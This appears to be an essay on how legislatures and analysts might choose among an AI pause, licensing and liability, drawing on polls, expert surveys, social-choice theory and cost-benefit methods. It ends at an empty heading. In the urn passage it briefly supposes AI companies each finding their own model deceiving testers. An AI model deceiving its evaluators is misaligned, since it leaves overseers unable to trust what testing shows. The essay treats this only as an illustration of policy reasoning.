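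These results fit the June poll. Most people will accept a pause when the alternative is to carry on as before, but many of them choose something milder when it is offered. Slowing down is only a preference about the pace of AI, though, and a legislature would still have to decide how to achieve it, for example by requiring a licence for each new model, taxing computing power or imposing a series of short pauses. The 47% might well disagree once they saw an actual bill, as the Fox News poll of December 2025 suggests.

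### Agreement that somebody should regulate

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes that Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, who were randomly selected from a national voter file and interviewed on 12–15 December. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Around nine in ten wanted someone to regulate AI, but they disagreed about who should do it. Of respondents, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten said nobody should.

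Industry self-regulation came first in one poll only because the pollsters split government into three options (states, Congress and the president), which together received 61%. The AI Policy Institute's June survey offered just two options, and voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Opinion looks nearly the same in the two polls, even though self-regulation came last in the second.

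The institute's question on preemption has a similar problem. Half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. Supporters of a preemptive federal law could instead add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state authority once Congress acts. The voters in the 50% group may not have meant either. Asking voters to choose between the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the existing state laws would have been more informative.

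### An experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited them in December 2025. Each person read pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, chose the one they preferred in each pair, and rated both from 1 to 7. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Varying several features at once, in what is called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

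Even the less popular features, such as an emphasis on innovation or control by companies, had average ratings above the midpoint of 4. These ratings resemble the support figures in ordinary polls, although they don't quite measure support relative to the status quo, since respondents couldn't choose to keep things as they were. Respondents' preferences were clearer when they chose between proposals. They picked proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Government control and international rules had leads of only about 3 points each.

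Those 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety, because both proposals in many pairs had the same objective. If the features were assigned at random with equal odds, a safety-first proposal beat an innovation-first one about 60% of the time. Voters in another Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by a much wider margin, 80% to 19%. In the experiment, people had to weigh the objective against who would be in charge and at what level, as they would with a real bill.

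However, the experiment does not measure how many people prefer each option. Suppose 40% of people always choose the safer proposal. The other 60% mildly prefer innovation but care more about who regulates and at what level, and they disagree with each other about both. They consider the objective only when the proposals are otherwise the same. When the objectives differ, this group chooses innovation in the quarter of pairs where everything else is equal and splits evenly in the rest. Safety then wins 62.5% of these contests, which would appear as a lead of about 12 points, although most people prefer innovation when all else is equal. Other polls make this unlikely for safety, but where the lead is only 3 points, most people could easily prefer the other option.

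The countries also differ in what they want, although people in all seven strongly supported regulating AI. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. In the two countries with the largest AI industries, Chinese respondents favoured national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in the other five favoured international rules, so shared support for regulation does not imply shared support for a treaty.

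### The missing comparison

None of these surveys asked people to choose among a pause, licensing and liability. The AI Policy Institute came closest with its choice between a pause and safety standards, but mandatory standards count as licensing only if developers also need permission. In another of its questions, about government review before release, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, although the description leaves out whether the government could refuse to approve a model.

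None of the options includes liability. The closest is "light-touch oversight", in which the government relies mostly on companies to test their models and steps in mainly after problems occur. It lost to formal review before release by 68% to 20%. But light-touch oversight, as described, doesn't make anyone pay for harm, so a voter could easily dislike it and still prefer liability to licensing.

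A useful poll would ask the same people to choose between the three policies in pairs, shown in random order, and would describe each policy's drawbacks as fully as its benefits. It would also include the actual status quo as a fourth option, which makes six pairs. Six questions is few compared with the 35 in the June survey.

### Popularity and merit

Even that poll would only show which policy people prefer. Whether licensing would prevent more harm than liability is partly a factual question, which most voters have had little reason to study. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the September resignations and warnings. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this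 result, since people can care about an issue that isn't in their top two. But many respondents may form their opinion on a pause or a licensing regime while reading the question, and such opinions can change quickly.

Some experts disagree sharply with the public, which prefers mandatory standards to nearly everything else. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy for the research organisation RAND. It used the Delphi method, in which the same people answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views. After three rounds on 11 kinds of measure, the specialists rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular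 actors among the least promising.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The panel judged feasibility as well as desirability, and its members became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. An expert could think mandatory standards would work very well but rate them below a voluntary scheme because Congress will never pass them. The panel met in January and February 2025, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois has since required yearly independent audits from 2028, so audits were more feasible than the panel thought, at least at state level.

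Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, got a much more favourable answer on audits by asking a different question. They surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, on the assumption that each was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator. Strict measures did well with feasibility largely assumed in this way. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and between 51% and 78% agreed for thresholds that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment, which resemble a conditional pause.

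But this survey has the same weakness as the public ratings. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible, and they judged a wide range of them effective, so their ratings are little help to a legislature that has time for only two or three. Uuk and colleagues therefore also asked the experts to pick their ten preferred measures. Incident reporting, audits and risk assessments before release stood out, each chosen by more than 40% of the experts. But 40% is only slightly above the 37% that a measure would get on average if everyone picked ten of the 27 at random.

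Both groups of experts favoured disclosure. Incentives to find and disclose risks were one of the RAND panel's two favourites, and Uuk and colleagues found between 70% and 91% agreement that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would be effective. The RAND panel considered incentives for disclosure, while the other group considered legal duties. Still, disclosure did well whether or not the experts had to consider feasibility, which is better evidence for it than a high rating in either study alone.

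## Does agreement count for less when people agree for conflicting reasons?

Polls and votes record which policies people prefer, but usually not what they expect those policies to do. A pause that lasts until researchers prove new AI systems safe might appeal to an optimist who expects it to end in six months and to a pessimist who expects it to last for decades. Both would tell a pollster that the pause beats the status quo, but at least one must be wrong about its length, and the optimist would probably not have agreed to a pause lasting decades.

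In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) calls unanimity spurious when everyone shares a preference for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor, traditional country that could have a free bridge to a rich neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life that it considers backward. The other group treasures that way of life, and wants the bridge because it expects the neighbour's businesses to take little interest. Mongin argues that because these reasons contradict each other, the groups' agreement is not a reason to build the bridge or a reason not to.

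Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 83%. Both are at least 85% sure of winning. No single estimate of the odds would make both of them willing to fight, and whoever wins, their gains and losses add up to −4. Gilboa and his co-authors conclude that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't conclude that society should forbid it.

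### A bet on how dangerous AI is

An AI law can work the same way. Suppose a federal law would override all state AI laws and create a panel that halts development if tests reveal serious danger. If AI proves very dangerous, the panel steps in, which AI safety campaigners (party 1) want and developers (party 2) do not. If AI proves fairly safe, the panel never acts, so developers escape the state rules, while the campaigners lose those protections and get nothing in return.

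| | Party's estimate of the chance that AI is very dangerous | Gain if it is | Gain if it isn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Party 2 | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |

Both parties prefer the law to the status quo, each with an expected gain of 0.7, but only because their forecasts differ. Whatever happens, one party gains 1 and the other loses 2. Let *p* be the chance that AI is very dangerous. Party 1's expected gain is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. Party 2's is −2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is below 1/3. So no single value of *p* would lead both parties to prefer the law.

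The parties here have opposed interests as well as different beliefs. If a dangerous AI would threaten developers' lives along with everyone else's, party 2 might also gain from a halt. If its −2 becomes +1, party 2 gains in either case, and any belief above 2/3 would support the law for both parties. In many disputes about AI risk, people likewise disagree about the probability of a catastrophe that almost all of them would want to prevent. A wide gap between forecasts therefore doesn't by itself make an agreement spurious.

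Agreements about who will make a decision later deserve more suspicion. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups who disagree about a proposed amendment but both support a two-thirds voting rule, because each believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Campaigners and developers could similarly both support a licensing law that leaves the standards to a future agency, if each group expects its own allies to run the agency.

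### Requiring a belief that everyone could share

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a rule to address this problem. One option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it, even if nobody actually holds those beliefs.

Their examples show how the rule works. Ann and Bill bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third, so both expect to profit. The bet fails the test because no single forecast would let them both expect to profit. Agnes has an idea for a start-up that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30% but agrees to provide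 the million in return for half the profit. Even though Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill, their deal passes because both would expect to profit under Agnes's forecast.

The federal law in the table fails this condition. If each party stood to gain 3 instead of 1, party 1 would benefit whenever *p* was above 0.4 and party 2 whenever it was below 0.6. The law would then meet the condition, because both parties would benefit if *p* were 0.5, even though neither believes *p* is close to that. The condition depends only on gains and losses, so a legislature could check it without asking the parties for their forecasts, which they might misstate to get their way.

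Unfortunately, the test is easy to pass when people consider extreme outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a scenario in which a policy brings everyone "eternal bliss" can make a failing policy pass. In the AI example, suppose legislators add a scenario in which the federal law averts human extinction, worth 100 to each party. A belief that gives this scenario a 10% chance and splits the rest evenly between the original two gives each party an expected gain of 9.55. The law now passes the test, even if both parties are certain that the new scenario will never happen.

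The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this by considering only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when people disagree, some of them must be wrong, and perhaps all of them. For AI policy the narrower range seems safer, because a scenario that no party believes in shouldn't justify an agreement between them. Many people also have no definite probability of an AI catastrophe in mind. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the original test may be too narrow for such people.

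### The case for taking people at their word

The repair sets aside people's actual beliefs. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two adults from betting with each other if they know that they disagree and nobody else gets hurt. He sees no good reason to respect people's tastes but not their beliefs, and points out that we cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. Someone who bets that oil will be expensive may think this is likely, or may value money more if it happens.

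*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) proves that anyone who accepts three modest-looking conditions must accept every trade that all its participants want. The argument adds two people to the oil bet. Cai shares Ann's forecast but will be nearly penniless if oil stays cheap, and Djal shares Bill's forecast but will be nearly penniless if oil becomes expensive.

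1. Ann could take her side of the bet against Cai, and Bill could take his against Djal. Each pair agrees about the odds, so a regulator should allow both trades.
2. If both trades are acceptable separately, they should be acceptable together.
3. The same payments would result if Ann bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. Removing the unrelated insurance deal should make no difference, so the regulator must allow Ann and Bill to bet.

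The shared-belief test has a real defect because it breaks the second condition. Ann and Cai pass, and so do Bill and Djal, but all four together fail because no single forecast suits both Ann and Bill. In legislation, two bills could pass the test separately but fail as a package, even though nobody's gains or losses had changed.

Duffie's objection is weaker for AI laws than for private bets. He sets aside harm to third parties, whereas an AI law binds millions of people who never agreed to it. He is also arguing against a ban, but a legislature can discount an agreement without banning anything, by asking for other evidence that the law is good. Mongin separates these two issues by distinguishing the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty. If citizens vote unanimously for a law, that may give the legislature the authority to pass it, even if their reasons conflict so badly that the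 vote is weak evidence that the law will do any good.

### Shared beliefs still leave rivals unranked

The repair adds a condition to ordinary unanimity, so it can cancel a ranking but not create one. As Gilboa and colleagues note, it leaves more options undominated. It might remove one of three policies from a shortlist because the support for it is spurious, but the other two would remain unranked. The removed policy could even be the best of the three if the party with the most at stake has the more accurate forecast.

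Parties can also disagree about which of two policies is better when both easily beat the status quo. Suppose a pause is worth 4 to each party if AI proves very dangerous and 1 if it doesn't, while liability is worth 2 to each party in either case. Both policies beat the status quo whatever the parties believe about the danger. The pause is better than liability if *p* is above 1/3, so party 1, which estimates *p* at 0.9, prefers the pause, and party 2, which estimates it at 0.1, prefers liability. The parties have identical interests and both reject the status quo, but they can't agree on a policy until they learn more about the danger.

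The 2004 paper that contains the duel offers a way to rank every option. It counts unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. It proves that society's beliefs must then be a weighted combination of individuals' beliefs, and society's values a weighted combination of their values. In the example, the pause ranks higher if party 1's forecast gets more than about 29% of the weight, and liability ranks higher if it gets less. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to decide how far to trust each forecast.

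### Agreeing without shared reasons

People often agree for different reasons without any of them being mistaken. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on a particular decision but not on the theory behind it. For example, judges with different philosophies can join the same ruling, and countries with very different traditions accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Sunstein defends such agreements partly on practical grounds, because a society that had to settle its deepest disagreements first would decide very little.

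Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, apply this idea to AI policy. They want researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who worry about the long-term risks of far more capable systems. They argue that cooperation makes sense when action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Their suggestions include rules on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

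These agreements can be genuine. If one person wants independent audits to detect bias and another wants them to detect help with bioweapons, a well-designed audit can satisfy both. But the duellists can't both get what they expect. A legislator could therefore test whether a coalition is sound by asking each member what they expect the law to do and checking whether all those expectations could be met at once.

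Mongin would set a higher standard for when agreement counts. In another version of his story, everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the destruction and the other wants only the comfort, but each thinks the bridge is worthwhile on balance. Mongin says even this agreement is no reason to build. That seems too strict, because both groups know what the bridge will do and prefer the result, as in any ordinary compromise. Gilboa and colleagues are more persuasive. They object only when the beliefs conflict, arguing that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

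Maas and Stix acknowledge drawbacks to their proposal. An agreement without shared reasons may collapse when circumstances change, or may cover only vague principles such as "responsible AI". Two groups may also agree too early, settling on one policy when further discussion might have led them to prefer another. Lacking a common theory is a particular problem when they compare rival policies, because choosing between audits and liability requires some view of which harms matter most and how they arise.

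### What people who disagree about AI risk have signed

The clearest recent test is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk written jointly by people who had published two well-known, opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within about a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect gradual change like that brought by electricity or the internet. Two months earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had explained why a middle ground was hard to find.

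They nevertheless agreed on fairly specific policies, including requiring developers of frontier AI to disclose their safety measures and having independent auditors evaluate systems during and after training. The Asterisk essay also supports stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and more technical expertise in government, and it opposes giving current AIs control of critical systems. The two camps see many such actions as sensible "in any possible future world". If they are right, the agreement passes the shared-belief test, since each measure is worthwhile on either forecast. But in the essay they do not choose between a pause, licensing and liability, and the forecasts matter much more for that choice. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has a stronger reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause than someone who expects decades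 of gradual adoption.

Broader coalitions have formed around more general aims. The backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. Hardin (2026) presents it as a statement of shared principles in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. A trade union and a group campaigning for a pause can both want humans to stay in charge of AI and still prefer different laws.

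In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The statement leaves open when and how to use those tools, so people who expect to need a slowdown soon can sign it alongside people who want the option only as insurance. Both positions can be reasonable, but the two groups may stop agreeing when somebody proposes an actual pause.

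Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that by September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down. The industry's proposals relied on cooperation between the companies and on some government regulation. Agreement among competitors could easily be spurious. A leading company might support a slowdown because it expects to keep its lead, while a company in fourth place might support one because it expects to catch up.

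*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed an accord containing voluntary safety commitments. Voluntary commitments leave open whether the law should require anything. One supporter of such an accord might see it as a step towards legislation and another as a way to avoid it, so they can't both get what they want.

The Asterisk essay is the most useful of these statements to a legislature because its measures are concrete and mostly concern disclosure. Disclosure can also correct agreements that rest on private information. Mongin illustrates this problem with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Anyone who draws white will assume that the other person probably drew black, and so that exactly one white ball was drawn. If both people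 say this, an observer can work out that both drew white and that both are wrong. Two AI companies would make the same mistake if each had caught its own model deceiving testers and assumed that the fault was rare. They might agree that a mild law was enough, then change their minds after reading each other's incident reports.

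## Can gains over the status quo be added up to rank the policies?

Votes and most polls do not record how much each person stands to gain. If analysts could measure everyone's welfare on one scale, they could add up the gains and see which policy has the larger total. Let W(A) and W(B) be total welfare under two policies, and W(S) total welfare under the status quo. The difference between the two gains is then

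[W(A) − W(S)] − [W(B) − W(S)] = W(A) − W(B).

The status quo cancels out. If analysts underestimate W(S) by 50, they overstate both gains by 50 and still rank the policies correctly.

This calculation doesn't count how many people agree. If everyone prefers a policy to the status quo, each person's gain is positive, but the total depends on how large the gains are. A policy with less support can therefore have a higher total. In the first invented example, Policy R has a higher total than Policy P, although everyone gains from P and three people in five lose from R.

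When analysts compare two policies' gains, the baseline cancels only if they measured both gains from the same baseline. Suppose a pause is worth 10 more than having no AI law in one study, and licensing is worth 8 more than the existing state laws in another. If the state laws are worth 3 more than no law, then licensing is worth 11 more than no law, which makes it better than the pause despite its smaller reported gain.

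### What governments require of their analysts

Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget explains how in Circular A-4. The Biden administration published a new version in November 2023, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025, as Robinson (2025) recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The 2003 version then came back into force, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

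Under the 2003 circular, an agency should compare its preferred rule with the baseline, examine alternatives, and report the additional benefits and costs of each alternative relative to the next less strict one. This is called incremental analysis. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the 2023 draft, likewise recommends reporting both total and incremental net benefits for alternatives of different strictness.

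British analysts follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which also covers regulations. They generally compare about five options, always including "business as usual". The others typically include the leading candidate, more and less ambitious versions of it, and an option that only just meets the government's objectives. The guidance advises against setting business as usual to zero and reporting only differences from it, partly because absolute figures make the options easier to compare with each other. Absolute figures would have prevented the mistake in the example of the pause and licensing studies.

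The American requirement applies to executive agencies and not to Congress, so legislators can choose between a pause and a licensing bill without such an analysis. Robinson notes that many agency analyses of major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates, and some have no numerical estimate of benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 White House memo under which agencies need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". If an agency compared repealing an AI rule with tightening it, some benefits of repeal might therefore be missing from the totals, and the totals could not rank the two options.

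### Net benefits and ratios

Analysts often summarise a policy by dividing its benefits by its costs. This can favour the wrong policy.

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Policy B | 300 | 150 | 150 | 2 |
| Moving from A to B | +200 | +130 | +70 | 1.5 |

Policy A has a much higher ratio of benefits to costs, but B leaves society 70 better off than A does. A country can pass the same licensing law only once, so the ratio is not a good guide here. It would be if a government could repeat A as often as it liked, since seven copies would cost 140 and bring benefits of 700.

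The ratio also depends on whether an analyst counts an effect as a cost or a negative benefit. As Robinson points out, this choice changes the totals on each side but not the net benefits. One large cost of a pause is that people get useful AI products later. Suppose B is a pause and this delay accounts for 130 of its costs. If an analyst subtracts the 130 from the benefits instead, B has benefits of 170 and costs of 20. Its ratio is then 8.5, which is better than A's, although its net benefit is still 150.

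Liability has a similar problem because compensation moves money from one party to another. The UK government advises that such transfers cancel out in the net benefit, but push the ratio of benefits to costs towards one if analysts count them as both. Suppose a liability rule prevents harm worth 40 at a cost of 10, for a ratio of 4. Adding 100 of compensation to both sides reduces the ratio to about 1.3, while the net benefit remains 30. British analysts are told not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below a threshold, and *Advice on Guidance* describes ratios as "not meaningful indicators of net benefits".

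### A break-even case

Nobody has a reliable figure for the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe, but analysts can work out how bad the catastrophe would have to be for each policy to be worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening under the status quo and would cause a loss of *H*. Licensing cuts the chance to 3% at a cost of 1, and a pause cuts it to 2% at a cost of 3.

Licensing has an expected net benefit of 0.02*H* − 1, which is positive if *H* is above 50. The pause has an expected net benefit of 0.03*H* − 3, which is positive if *H* is above 100. The difference between the pause and licensing is 0.01*H* − 2, so the pause is better only if *H* is above 200.

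| Loss from a catastrophe (*H*) | Net benefit of licensing | Net benefit of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 |
| 400 | 7 | 9 |

If one legislator estimates the loss at 150 and another at 400, they will agree that both policies beat the status quo. But the first should vote for licensing and the second for the pause. Their agreement doesn't determine which policy is better, because it implies only that both estimates are above 100.

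The ratio of benefits to costs would not help either. It is 0.02*H* for licensing and 0.01*H* for the pause, so licensing has twice the pause's ratio however bad the catastrophe would be.

The UK government calls break-even points like these "switching values". Its guidance suggests asking at what value the preferred option's net benefit would become negative, and at what value another option would become more attractive. For the pause, these values are 100 and 200, and the win-win argument addresses only the first.

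The second answer is also more sensitive to errors in estimating a policy's effect. If the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 2.5% instead of 2%, the loss at which it beats the status quo rises from 100 to 120. The loss at which it beats licensing rises from 200 to 400, because the pause now removes only half a percentage point more risk than licensing does. An estimate good enough to show that a policy beats the status quo may be far too rough to rank it against a close rival.

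The 5% baseline risk does not affect the comparison between the pause and licensing if the pause leaves a 2% risk and licensing a 3% risk whatever the baseline is. But each policy might instead remove a fixed share of the baseline risk, which in the example is three fifths for the pause and two fifths for licensing. If the baseline were 10%, the pause would then leave 4% and licensing 6%, and the pause would be better once *H* exceeded 100. People who disagree about the baseline can therefore rank the policies differently, even though W(S) cancels out, because the baseline affects how much risk each policy leaves.

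### When the loss happens and who bears it

Analysts usually give less weight to future losses, using a yearly discount rate. The 2003 circular uses rates of both 3% and 7%. Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 400 in 20 years, while the costs of both policies fall now. At 3%, the loss counts as about 221, so the pause is better than licensing. At 7%, it counts as about 103, so licensing is better, though both policies still beat the status quo.

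British analysts discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, which makes the same loss count as 297. But the UK government normally appraises regulations over ten years, which would leave out a catastrophe in year 20. Analysts can agree a longer period with the Treasury for some proposals, and a law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would seem to need one.

The ranking can also depend on which countries' residents are counted. British appraisals generally count only effects on UK residents. The 2003 American circular focuses on citizens and residents of the United States, and calls for effects abroad to be reported separately. If a catastrophe would cost Americans 150 and the whole world several thousand, the domestic total favours licensing and the world total favours the pause, provided that most of the policies' costs fall on Americans. Cordes, discussing environmental rules,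 suggests a middle course of counting benefits to foreigners at whatever Americans would be willing to pay for them, which he thinks may be less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit.

### Delaying AI to learn about its harms

The break-even case treats the risk as known, but a policy can also affect how quickly regulators learn about the risk. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) analyses this with a two-period model. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period. If AI is harmful, adoption also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The regulator starts with an estimate *μ* of the chance that AI is harmful, and multiplies second-period results by a discount factor *δ*.

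If *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, a regulator who could never learn anything should allow adoption when *μ* is below 25%, because the expected value of adoption in each period, *b* − *μd*, is then positive.

In the main version of the model, harm is more likely to come to light the more widely people adopt AI. Full adoption in the first period shows the regulator for certain whether AI is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw it, the expected value of adopting in full at once is

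*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The last term is the second-period benefit, which society gets only if AI proves harmless. With these numbers, the whole expression is positive if *μ* is below about 39%. (The formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript gives 61%, apparently because of a sign error.) A regulator may therefore want adoption even if they expect it to do more harm than good in the first period, because it would reveal whether AI is harmless.

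If adoption cannot be reversed, however, immediate full adoption is best only if *μ* is below about 15%. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% should therefore allow full adoption immediately if AI can be withdrawn later, but start more slowly if it can't.

Gans contrasts this with an earlier model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which regulators learn as time passes whether or not anyone adopts AI. Regulators then learn just as much while they wait, so waiting has less of a downside and the argument for delay is stronger. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the harm. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where the harms may become clear only when many people use AI. Regulators could not learn from an extinction after it happened, but they might learn about the risk from smaller accidents or laboratory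 tests.

The model compares faster adoption with slower adoption, so it bears more directly on a pause than on licensing or liability. It also shows that the break-even case assumes researchers learn something during the pause. If they don't, the risk may return to 5% when the pause ends, and the country will have given up 3 only to delay it.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

All these totals add one person's gains to another's losses. In the 1930s, some economists argued that there was no scientific way to do this, since nobody can observe whether a gain matters more to one person than a loss does to another. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks responded in 1939 with what is now called the Kaldor–Hicks test. A change passes if compensation could turn it into a Pareto improvement. A pause could pass because the public would in principle be willing to buy out the AI companies' shareholders,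 but shareholders who receive nothing would still be worse off.

The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose a hospital and a university both need computing time and security audits. Both prefer one unit of each service to two units of the same service, and two units of the same service to only one unit.

| | Hospital receives | University receives |
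|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 units of computing time | 1 audit |
| Policy B | 1 unit of computing time | 2 audits |

1. Moving from A to B helps the university and hurts the hospital. But the university could give the hospital an audit. The hospital would then have one of each, which it prefers to its two units of computing time under A, and the university would be no worse off than before. The move passes.
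2. Moving from B to A helps the hospital and hurts the university. But the hospital could give the university a unit of computing time. The university would then have one of each, which it prefers to its two audits under B, and the hospital would be no worse off than before. This move passes too.

Each policy is therefore an improvement on the other. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. This removes the contradiction, but it leaves A and B unranked.

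Money values can cause the opposite problem, in which neither change passes. Suppose some residents would pay at most 40 for legal protection from a risky AI product, because they don't have much money, but would demand 100 to give that protection up. The developer values the freedom to release the product at 70. If the law allows the release, the residents' 40 is too little to compensate the developer for a ban, and if the law forbids it, the developer's 70 is too little to compensate the residents for lifting the ban, so the status quo wins either way.

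In such cases the baseline no longer cancels out, because the value people place on a policy depends on what they already have. The subtraction at the start of this section works only if W(A) is the same whichever baseline the analysts use.

### Whose gains count for more

Standard cost-benefit analysis treats a pound as equally valuable whoever receives it. The UK government also allows analysts to give more weight to poorer people's gains, on the grounds that an extra £1,000 matters more to them. Analysts calculate a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the national median gets about 0.41.

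These weights can reverse a ranking even when everybody gains. In this example, the poorer group has half the national median income and the richer group has twice the median.

| | Gain to poorer group | Gain to richer group | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 100 | 110 | 65 |
| Policy B | 50 | 20 | 70 | 131 |

Both groups prefer both policies to the status quo. Policy A has the higher total if the exponent in the formula is below 0.5, and Policy B does if it is above. The UK government bases its figure of 1.3 on a review of international evidence, and also requires analysts to show the unweighted totals.

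Cordes opposes putting such weights into the main result. He argues that they merge efficiency and fairness into a single number. He also argues that the assumption that extra income matters less to richer people rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, especially when analysts compare different people. He would rather show who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to decision-makers. That would make the disagreement easier to see, but a legislature choosing between A and B would still have to decide how much each group's gains matter. Counting every dollar equally is one such decision, and is the same as setting the exponent in the British formula to zero.

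## When every party gains from several agreements, what selects one?

A legislature can pass a law over the objections of the people who lose by it, but a treaty binds only the states that join. Each state therefore compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed. Bargaining theory calls these no-deal outcomes, taken together, the disagreement point. Several deals may be better than that point for every party, and the parties then have to choose among them.

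Suppose two states could jointly adopt a pause, licensing or liability. In this invented example, the last three columns are calculated from the two states' gains.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Pause | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Licensing | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| Liability | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Both parties prefer every deal to no deal, and all three deals are on the Pareto frontier, because switching from one to another always makes one party worse off. Three well-known rules each select a different deal. Maximizing the total gain selects the pause. Maximizing the Nash product, which is one party's gain multiplied by the other's, selects licensing. Maximizing the minimum gain selects liability, under which the party that gains less still gains 5.

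### The reasoning behind each rule

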